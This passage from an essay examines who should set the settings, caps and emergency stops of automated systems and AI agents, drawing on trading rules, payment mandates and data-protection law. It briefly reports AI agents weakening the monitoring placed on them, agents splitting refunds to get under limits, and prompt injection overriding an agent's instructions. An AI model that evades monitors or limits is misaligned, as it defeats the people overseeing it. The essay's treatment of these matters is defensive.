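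Some decisions also have few past results to draw on. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) compares inspecting car parts for paint defects with choosing a site for a factory. In its example, AI inspects familiar parts alone because the manufacturer has thousands of labelled examples of paintwork. Companies rarely choose a factory site, and a mistake can have severe consequences, so the paper suggests that AI could screen locations and challenge people's reasoning while people stay involved in the choice.

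An options trader's volatility estimate affects every quote, but that doesn't determine who should make it. The desk can calculate the actual volatility once the period is over, so it can record the trader's estimates beside a model's and see which are closer. If the model's are consistently closer, the trader has no good reason to keep control of that setting. The people who answer for the firm's money should decide how much it is willing to lose if both estimates are wrong, because that is a choice of values.

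When the likely loss from a bad setting is small, software can choose the setting and a person can check a sample of its choices. When the likely loss is large and the question is factual, the person or software with the better track record should decide, and the decision should be checked using data that the setting doesn't affect. A choice between people's interests should be made by someone accountable to those people, who can use the software's figures where they help.

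### Twenty thousand refunds

In the invented shop with the $15 postage rule, the agent pays $5 too much for postage on each of 20,000 refund requests a month. It also makes a mistake in 1% of cases, such as refunding the wrong item, and each mistake costs $40.

| Question | Postage rule | One refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions reached | 20,000 a month | 1 |
| Effect of a $1 error | $20,000 a month | $1 |
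| When an error would show | Perhaps not until someone reviews the accounts | Often when the customer complains or staff check the item |
| Undoing the harm | Very hard, with 20,000 customers to ask for $5 each | Usually possible if the customer was underpaid |
| Better information | Receipts for the cost, managers for the policy | The agent, from the order and any photographs |
| Correct answer? | Partly | Mostly |

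The monthly costs are:

- postage rule: 20,000 × $5 = $100,000
- slips: 20,000 × 1% × $40 = $8,000
- reviewing every case for two minutes: 667 hours × $50 = about $33,000
- spending ten hours on the rule: 10 × $50 = $500

Reviewing every case would cost about four times as much as all the slips together, so it would lose money even if the reviewer caught every slip. The reviewer would probably also miss the larger problem, because each $15 payment correctly follows the rule. Spending ten hours on the rule would recover its cost within a month if it reduced the overpayment by 2.5 cents per request.

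Someone could spend half of those hours comparing the rule with 100 postage receipts, at three minutes each. If postage costs have a standard deviation of $4, the average of 100 receipts is accurate to within about 80 cents (2 × $4/√100), so a $5 error would be obvious. They could spend the other five hours on a question that can't be settled by checking receipts, for example whether the shop should pay for postage when a customer simply changed their mind.

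The check is worth repeating because customers who receive too much rarely complain. Comparing payments with receipts every week would limit the loss to about $23,000.

If the rule were $5 too low instead, the shop would appear to save $100,000 a month, and its customers would bear the loss. Someone therefore has to decide whose losses to count before estimating the total.

### When reviewing cases wins

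Two minutes of a reviewer's time costs $1.67. Reviewing a case is worthwhile if

chance of a slip × cost of a slip × share the reviewer catches > $1.67

For the shop, assuming the reviewer catches half of the slips, the left side is 1% × $40 × 50% = 20 cents. Changing the numbers can reverse the result:

| Situation | Monthly loss from the rule | Cost of checking the rule | Slips prevented by case review | Cost of case review |
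| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | $100,000 | $500 | $4,000 | $33,333 |
| Slips cost $400 each | $100,000 | $500 | $40,000 | $33,333 |
| Slips cost $400 each, rule only 2 cents too generous | $400 | $500 | $40,000 | $33,333 |

When slips cost $400 each, checking the rule and reviewing individual cases are both worth doing. If the rule is nearly right, only case review pays for itself that month. But the shop can't know the rule is nearly right until someone checks it, and over a year even a 2-cent error in the rule would cost $4,800.

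The shop will usually do best by reviewing only some requests. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 requests involve expensive goods, and 10 of the 200 slips occur in those requests and cost $400 each. The other 190 slips cost about $21 each, so the total is still $8,000. Reviewing the 500 expensive requests takes under 17 hours and costs $833. A reviewer who caught half of those ten slips would save $2,000. Reviewing the other 19,500 requests would cost $32,500 and save at most $4,000.

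Even the selective review loses money unless the reviewer is attentive enough to catch about 21% of the slips, and the testers in Anthropic's trial caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Incorrect refunds may be easier to spot than dangerous code, and the shop could test whether they are by planting a few incorrect refunds among the real ones.

A very small shop might not need a postage rule. If it gets 50 requests a month, a person could decide each one for a total of $83.

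### If AI judgement keeps improving

Most of the case for keeping a setting with a person could weaken as AI improves. A setting needs care when it affects many actions, has strong effects, or can cause mistakes that are discovered late or harm that can't be undone, but none of these is a reason to prefer a person to a machine. If an AI system set postage rules more accurately than a manager, the fact that 20,000 requests depend on a rule would be a reason to let the system set it.

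The argument that people should decide because they have better information is already weakening in some tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. The best policy would still have people judge 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with the older model, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation, down from 2.3. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%, or about 340 more errors per 10,000 statements.

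These are predictions based on how members of the public responded in 2024, so specialists might add more. But the comparison could understate Sol's ability. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found the answer key wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Showing that AI chooses settings well will take longer than showing that it handles single actions well. An agent with 20,000 refunds a month can build up a record within days, but a postage rule revised once a year gives only one result a year, so 59 clean results would take 59 years. A developer could pool results from many shops, though their customers and policies would differ. Managers have equally short records, so the lack of evidence is mainly a reason to test a new rule on a small share of requests before applying it to all of them.

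People might still be useful as an independent check, because when one model proposes a rule, applies it and assesses the results, the same error can affect all three steps. But in Anthropic's trial, people caught few of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. The postage receipts would give the shop an independent check, and either a person or a program could compare them with the rule.

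The argument from legitimacy depends least on AI making mistakes. Even a perfect prediction of how little customers will accept doesn't justify paying them that little. But the argument doesn't rule out giving such choices to AI. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepted that the question "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. For example, members of a cooperative could knowingly vote to let an AI system weigh their interests, while keeping the power to withdraw that authority.

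AI might also learn to predict what people value, which would make some choices about values partly questions of fact. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores this possibility in advance care planning, where people consider what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Users in the study tried an AI agent as a patient's proxy. Research on such proxies is still at an early stage, according to the paper. A reliable prediction could be very valuable to the family of an unconscious patient. But a patient who can still speak may change their mind, so a doctor should ask them even if the predictions have been accurate so far.

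## How should limits and stops be set?

Limits determine how much freedom software has when it applies a setting. Economists have studied a similar problem, where a boss delegates a decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. The boss needs to give the delegate enough freedom to use that knowledge, but not so much that the delegate's own preferences determine the outcome.

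### The best cap

In a simple version of the delegation problem, the boss does best by letting the delegate choose anything within a single range. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits this classic 1977 result to the economist Bengt Holmström.

Suppose the right action, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the delegate knows it. The delegate prefers θ + b. The boss's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen action and θ. Without a limit, the delegate always chooses θ + b, so the loss is b².

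Now the boss adds a cap, c. The delegate still chooses θ + b when that is below the cap, and otherwise chooses c. The boss's expected loss is

(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

where the first term covers the cases in which the cap has no effect and the second covers the rest. As c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when

c = 1 − b

This holds when the bias b is below one half. With a stronger bias, the boss learns nothing useful from the delegate's choice and should fix the action at 0.5.

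If b is 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, and the delegate reaches it whenever θ is above 0.8. In those cases θ averages 0.9, so the cap equals the boss's best guess at the right action.

| Rule, with b = 0.1 | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| No cap | 0.0100 |
| Cap of 1.0 | 0.0093 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.0100 |
| Cap of 0.7 | 0.0153 |
| Action fixed at 0.5 | 0.0833 |

The best cap reduces the loss by only 13% compared with full freedom, and a cap below 0.8 is worse than none. Fixing the action in advance produces more than eight times the loss of full freedom. A well-informed delegate with a small bias should therefore have a loose limit. A larger bias justifies a tighter one. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, which cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0.054. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions under which a single range is best, and shows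 that they hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

### Bias and malfunction

The model assumes that the delegate knows the right action and that the boss knows the size of the bias. An advertising platform's bidding software fits these assumptions fairly well, since the platform knows more about the auctions and can gain when the advertiser spends more. There is no such conflict of interest when a trading desk uses its own software, and the main danger is a malfunction.

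Suppose the delegate with b = 0.1 malfunctions 1% of the time and chooses 10 when it does. Without a cap, the malfunctions add about 0.90 to the expected loss, which is 90 times the loss from the bias. A cap of either 0.9 or 1.0 reduces the added loss to about 0.003, so for limiting the damage from malfunctions, having a cap matters far more than its exact level.

The two purposes also call for different responses when software reaches a limit. In the model, the delegate reaches the best cap 20% of the time, and this doesn't indicate a problem. But software that works properly should almost never reach a limit meant for malfunctions, so someone should investigate whenever software reaches one.

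Ball and Gao also consider a delegate who must work to learn θ. A delegate with little freedom has little reason to do that work. This probably matters less for software than for the people who choose its settings, because an employee who can change a target by only 2% has little reason to study what the target should be.

### Each action, the total and the speed

Trading firms have the longest experience with limits on software. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, says its recommendations also apply to AI. It starts with a maximum size for each order, which catches typing errors. It also recommends that systems refuse an order if nobody has set a size limit for that instrument. The same rule for prices would have stopped HanMag's program, which kept trading after a bad input removed its price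 range.

Limits on single actions miss large actions that software has split into small ones. If an agent can refund up to $500 without approval, it can refund $2,000 in four parts. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, by trying smaller refunds after a large one is rejected. Only a limit on the total catches this. Citigroup's London desk lacked such a limit for its basket of shares.

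A total has to include actions that are still in progress. FIA recommends counting orders that a firm has sent but not yet filled, because all of them might be filled. A total also has to include related actions that have separate limits. Dakota, a payments company, lets a customer give an agent a separate budget for each payee. Four payees with $500 each allow $2,000 of spending, and adding a fifth raises that to $2,500 even though nobody has changed the budget per payee. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. FIA accepts that some firms can't limit their total position because they trade through several systems. It describes the limit as a "speed bump" to use alongside checks after the trade.

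A limit on speed restricts how much software can do before someone stops it. FIA's one firm exception is that such a limit should never block a cancellation, because a program that had sent too many orders would then be unable to withdraw them. Speed limits miss errors that build up slowly. One exchange told Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect a runaway program that moved prices a lot, but not one that accumulated a position gradually.

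FIA also describes a limit on repetition, which disables a strategy after a set number of completed trades until an authorised person turns it back on. Such a limit might have stopped Knight's faulty server, which kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete. The right number depends on the strategy, though, and a busy firm would need a high one.

Every check takes time. In the Chicago Fed's 2012 study, most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies so they could trade faster.

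### Spending mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar limits to agents that shop. The user signs a *mandate*, a digital document that authorises a purchase. PYMNTS reported that Google donated the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins.

In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who is present approves the final basket, while a user who will be away signs an "open" mandate that sets conditions for a later purchase. The documentation's examples are buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the open one.

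AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate limits for the size of each payment and for the total budget, and the user can also restrict the payees, the dates and the number of payments. A limit of $100.50 a month for 12 months would allow $1,206, but a budget of $1,000 would block the tenth full payment. The budget only works if someone keeps a running total. If two $600 payments arrive together under a $1,000 budget and the system checks both before recording either, both will pass. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tries to prevent this by forbidding an agent from making a second attempt with a mandate unless the first was rejected.

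The checks must run in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input, not in a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, overrides the agent's instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

A mandate limits how much a user can lose, but the agent can still make a bad purchase within the limits. An agent allowed to spend $1,000 on two tickets near the stage could spend $990 on seats behind a pillar. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can ask the user to confirm, but a merchant with bad seats to sell may not ask.

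People can also write the limit incorrectly, and because a limit is a setting too, the error affects every payment. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which looks like dollars. If software mistook cents for dollars, a $200 limit, written as 20000, would become a $20,000 limit.

### Releasing a setting in stages

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025 after it changed settings across the whole network within seconds. According to InfoQ (2026), the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. The company already released new software in stages and returned to the old version if something went wrong, but it didn't release settings this way. Cloudflare acknowledged that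 such speed is useful but "rarely necessary", and began to release settings in stages too. In May 2026, it announced that it had finished this work, which it believes would have prevented both outages.

If a bad setting causes a visible failure in a share p of actions, a trial of n independent actions reveals it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of actions that fail | Chance that 100 actions reveal it | Chance that 1,000 actions reveal it | Actions needed for a 95% chance |
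| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 5,990 |

A trial of 100 actions is enough to catch a common failure, but more often than not it will miss one that occurs once in every 200 actions. A 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once requires about 3/p actions, where p is the probability that it occurs in any one action.

Staged release would have prevented most of the loss at HanMag, because almost any quote would have shown the problem. At the firm's average loss per trade, a trial of 100 trades would have cost about 120 million won instead of 46.2 billion. Those trades would have taken less than half a second, so even a setting that changes every morning can go through a trial if software checks the results.

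The formula counts only detected failures, so a trial would probably miss an extra cent on every purchase. A trial can also miss problems that arise only in unusual conditions, such as a holiday sale, or that take weeks to appear. Staging also delays good changes, which matters when the change is a defence against an attack already under way.

### Automatic stops

A *kill switch* blocks new orders from a trading firm and usually cancels those still waiting. FIA considers it a last resort that people should use only after judging the situation, and suggests that good limits may make it redundant. But HanMag lost all its equity in about a minute, which left no time for people to do that. FIA also represents the firms that would lose money from unnecessary stops. In the Chicago Fed's study, every exchange and two-thirds of the firms that traded their own money had experienced at least one runaway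 program.

Software can stop fast enough, but it will sometimes stop for no good reason. Suppose it checks a trading desk's results every minute during a 390-minute trading day, and halts trading if a minute's result is more than three standard deviations below average. If results follow a bell curve, chance alone will cause a halt about every other day. With a threshold of four standard deviations, it will cause one about every 81 days.

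If real faults occur on one day in 1,000, the lower threshold produces about 526 false stops for each real fault, and the higher one about 12. If each false stop costs $10,000, the lower threshold is worth using only if catching a fault saves more than about $5.3 million, compared with about $120,000 for the higher one. The higher threshold misses more small faults. Real markets also have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so false stops would be more common than these figures suggest and would happen mostly when markets were already in trouble.

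Even a justified stop can leave a firm exposed. A trading desk that is halted while holding $100 million of shares, whose price typically moves 2% a day, could easily lose $2 million by the next day. FIA notes that a kill switch can allow orders that reduce risk while it blocks the rest. FIA also wants firms to be able to decline a service that cancels their orders when they lose their connection to the exchange, because some of those orders may be there to reduce a position. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can cause a similar problem, because each copy may be missing records that the other has.

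Restarting is also risky. One firm in the Chicago Fed's study had a second runaway program because someone introduced a new bug while fixing the first. A trial of 100 orders after the repair might have caught the new bug.

### When every system asks for help at once

A system that reaches a limit can stop, or it can ask a person what to do. Asking catches cases that no rule anticipated, but it depends on someone being free to answer.

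On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at once that replies were slow and waiting cars added to the congestion. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

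In an invented example, 1,500 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Thirteen people can keep up if the questions arrive evenly, but if all the cars send their questions at once, the last one waits almost an hour. Planning for the average number of questions fails because the same event can prompt many cars to send questions at the same time.

AWS advises companies that run agents to monitor how many requests are waiting for review and to set a time after which a request goes to a second reviewer or the system takes a safe default action. Sending requests to more reviewers would have helped Waymo in San Francisco only if it could have found enough of them at once. The right default also depends on the system, because a refund can wait but a car that waits in a junction blocks other cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some of Waymo's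 taxis were blocking one another and that clearing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car separately.

Some stops are meant to halt everyone. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) gives the example of the "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in American markets in May 2010, when a brief pause in futures trading gave buyers and sellers time to return. The guide warns that any pause makes it harder for firms to manage the risks they already have, and it recommends keeping pauses short.

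### Who may change a limit

The cap in the economic model works only if someone other than the delegate controls it. If the delegate could raise the cap, it would do so whenever it wanted to choose more than 0.9, and the boss's expected loss would return to 0.0100. FIA recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits where possible, and that traders be unable to override a broker's kill switch. Citigroup had no such separation in practice, and its traders changed their own limits hundreds of times without the required approval.

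Agents need the same separation, especially since some of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring placed on them. If an agent can edit the file that contains its spending limit, the limit isn't binding. AWS recommends enforcing such rules at a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent that every action must pass through. Dakota accepts changes to a mandate only from people it recognises as signers.

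Separating the people who set limits from the people who trade has a drawback, because those who know a strategy best are usually the ones using it. FIA leaves the limit on repeated trades to the trading firm because the right number depends on the strategy. Inside the firm, a trader could propose a higher limit and a risk manager could approve it for one day, after which the limit would return to its old value. AP2 similarly recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time for its task.

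Lowering a limit usually needs less scrutiny than raising it. Dakota's signers can always remove a payee, since that can only reduce what the agent spends, but they can't add one without an overall ceiling. But if someone lowers a trading desk's limit below the position it already holds, the desk must still be able to sell.

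## What does the law require a human to decide?

Financial regulation mostly governs the limits on automated trading, while data-protection law gives people rights over individual decisions about them. Neither generally requires a person to choose an automated system's target.

### What trading firms must control

The main American rule, the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. A broker must reject orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds it set in advance, both for each customer and for itself as a whole. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size.

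These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the legal compliance checks, but it can't hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. When the SEC acted against Knight under this rule, it objected that the chief executive had certified only that Knight had processes for its controls, not that the controls complied.

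The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires an emergency stop, which the equivalent American rule doesn't mention. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. A firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so it can stop one program without stopping the rest. RTS 6 doesn't specify who should use the stop, but compliance staff must either have access to it or always be able to reach someone who does.

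The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both watch its trading live, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At HanMag's average pace, five seconds meant almost 1,400 trades and a loss of 1.6 billion won. RTS 6 therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It assigns several decisions to particular people:

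| Decision | Who must make it |
| --- | --- |
| Start using an algorithm, or update it substantially | A person chosen by senior management |
| Send an order that a limit has blocked | A designated person, after the risk team has verified it, and only in exceptional cases |
| Restart a strategy that stopped after too many repetitions | A designated member of staff |
| Change the limits on a client who trades through the firm's connection | The firm, never the client |

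The list doesn't include the options trader's volatility estimate. Firms must record who made and who approved each material change to their trading software. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, defines a material change in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to one. But the volatility estimate is a routine input to the software, and the trader may revise it several times a day, so an ordinary revision probably doesn't count. The law leaves the estimate to the firm and focuses on how much the firm can lose by it.

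### What supervisors found

ESMA's guidance followed a review prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, which a mistaken Citigroup order had set off. The guidance isn't binding, but ESMA doesn't consider a block to be a hard limit if a trader or trading desk can override it. Firms should also apply limits to the whole order as well as to each piece, so that traders can't get round them by splitting an order.

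For soft limits, ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to dismiss a warning, such as entering the order again. With that safeguard, Citigroup's trader might still have typed 58 million into the wrong box a second time, but could hardly have dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes another good practice in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), in which staff write down why they released an order and a supervisor reviews the reasons. The report also recommends a substitute source of prices in case the usual one fails, which Citigroup needed on the day its value field showed −58,000,000.

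FINRA found brokers that had set their limits at unreasonable levels or changed them during the day without approval. Some had no procedure for returning a temporary limit to its old value. Others let an exchange set their financial limits, although the rule requires brokers to control these themselves. FINRA doesn't say how many firms had these problems.

The British regulator, the FCA, reported more encouraging findings. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some firms had not clearly established who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood poorly how they worked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator required two firms to attest to their progress. The sample is small, but it suggests that firms find it easier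 to install controls than to decide who is responsible for them.

A firm can't avoid these rules by having a person approve each order. ESMA considers trading algorithmic whenever a computer chooses an order's price, timing or size, even if a trader must authorise the order first. Under data-protection law, by contrast, a person's involvement can change which rules apply.

### When a score is the decision

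Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

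An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, which gives it a reason to add one who does very little. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by the London public-sector technology group LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must be competent, and the review must come in time to affect the decision.

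The EU's highest court considered a related way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score for a person known as OQ, and a lender then refused OQ a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to the National Law Review's summary.

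Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, explains that the court relied on the German judges' account of lending practice, where a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority, but the score had most of the real authority. The ruling matters for anyone who supplies numbers that others act on. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the credit agency, and not just the lender, now has to comply with Article 22.

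Even after this ruling, Article 22 applies to an individual's score, not to the formula that produces it or the cut-off applied to it. Suppose a lender sets its cut-off too high and wrongly refuses 5,000 people. If 100 of them ask for a human review and half of those succeed, the right to a review corrects 1% of the errors. If the reviewers apply the same cut-off, it corrects none. The requests could expose the faulty cut-off, but only if someone at the lender counts them and asks why there are so many.

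### Britain's looser rule

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. According to the National Law Review, the stricter rules still apply to especially sensitive data, such as health records.

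Much now depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on each file is involved in some sense, and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. The safeguards also share the old rule's weakness, because each helps one person at a time, usually after the decision.

### The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

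These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A score like SCHUFA's is therefore already subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, but will not be subject to Article 14 of the AI Act until December 2027.

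Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns a system's outputs and its operation. An overseer must be able to reject a low ranking for one job applicant, but the article doesn't require anyone to choose or approve the score below which all applicants fail. Other parts of the Act come closer to regulating settings like that score. Providers have to assess and reduce a system's risks before selling it, and the Act's preamble calls for built-in limits that the system can't override.

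The high-risk list also covers only some of the activities that people control through settings. It includes AI that targets job advertisements, where skewed delivery can keep people from seeing an opening. ESMA notes that the list doesn't currently include AI used for algorithmic trading, though the EU reviews the list every year.

### Singapore's framework and a British appeal

In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for companies that use AI agents. Under it, companies should restrict an agent's tools and access before deploying it, make particular people responsible for it, choose checkpoints at which a person must give approval, such as before an irreversible action, and check whether this oversight works. Each company still has to decide where the checkpoints go, and that decision is itself a setting. The restriction on access would probably have helped PocketOS most.

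On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The appeal is addressed to governments and does not yet require anything specific of a company that uses a bidding program or a coding agent.

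Debates over autonomous weapons show how hard it may be to turn such a principle into rules. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report. Within a year the phrase was central to United Nations talks, but it still has no agreed definition and isn't part of international humanitarian law. Most parties support the idea but disagree about what it would require.

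### Robodebt

People chose the most important setting in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and their choice was unlawful. From 2015, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their tax records, which often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure evenly into 26 fortnights and treated any shortfall in the reported income as a sign of overpayment. The government then issued debts to recipients who couldn't show otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from years earlier.

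Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income while on them. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they had no work.

In 2021, when approving a settlement, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of this. In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

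The commission traced the rule to officials and ministers. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet left out this advice and indicated that no new legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal position had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

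Reviews of single cases uncovered the problem. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the rule, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients couldn't rely on them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. A right to human review, like the one in Article 22, would have cancelled some debts sooner, but ending the scheme required someone with the duty and the power to reconsider the rule in light of what the reviews found.

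### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that most relied on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which research shows they do badly. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to use, and can shift the blame from those who chose the system to the official at the end of the process.

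Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification. Under this proposal, the agency running Robodebt would have had to defend the averaging rule publicly before sending the first debt notice.

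Bad oversight may be a reason to improve oversight, since performance depends partly on design. People in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of unwanted actions when the prompts were clear. Under Green's proposal, an agency could present such results as evidence, but they would have to come from its own reviewers doing their real work, and 60% may not be good enough for a decision about someone's income.

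A more serious objection is that a person's right to a hearing doesn't depend only on how many errors hearings correct. Someone who has lost their benefits may need to explain facts that no form covered, and may reasonably expect an answer from a person who can change the result. This is a good reason to keep appeals, but it doesn't support a government's claim that having them proves its rule is sound.

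Public review might not have stopped Robodebt either. Cabinet members could have asked about the proposal's legality when it came to them, but they relied on what officials told them. Green's method needs someone outside the agency who can see the legal advice and has no stake in the promised savings.

The critique applies less to the trading rules, because they depend less on anyone's attention. A supervisor can test whether a hard limit blocks an oversized order, but can't easily test whether an official is thinking. An annual certificate can still falsely reassure people, as Knight's did.

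### Who is liable?

When a person chooses the setting and software chooses the action, regulators usually hold the organisation responsible. Under RTS 6, a trading firm stays fully responsible when it buys its software or hires someone else to run it. ESMA adds that a firm can't transfer this responsibility by contract, though a contract can oblige a supplier to help with testing and records. In the Citigroup and Knight cases, regulators fined the firms.

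Courts have taken a similar approach to statements made by AI. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because the chatbot on its website had given the customer wrong information about a discount. The airline had suggested that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

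Contracts between two programs are harder to judge, because the law on mistakes often depends on what each side knew. In 2017, a fault cut off the price data on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. The trading firm B2C2's software fell back on an emergency price its programmer had written in, and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that a program of this kind has no knowledge, so what mattered was what the programmer knew when writing it. The programmer hadn't set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost.

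HanMag's attempt to recover its money from Cassia failed for similar reasons. In both cases, the judges examined what a person was thinking when they chose the setting, because no person was deciding on the individual trades. This works reasonably well when the program contains a fixed price. But if an AI agent writes its own offers during a negotiation, its instruction could be as general as "get a good deal", so there may be no moment when a person decided on the terms for judges to examine.

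People harmed by faulty software may also have a claim against its maker. New EU rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the rules protect only private individuals, and only against injury, damage to property and loss of data. A business in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts to claim for its lost database, as would an advertiser that paid too much for its sales.

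When HanMag failed, South Korea allowed a mistaken derivatives trade to be corrected only if both sides agreed. A month later, the FSC announced that the exchange would gain the power to cancel trades that threatened market settlement, and that firms placing erroneous orders would pay a penalty.
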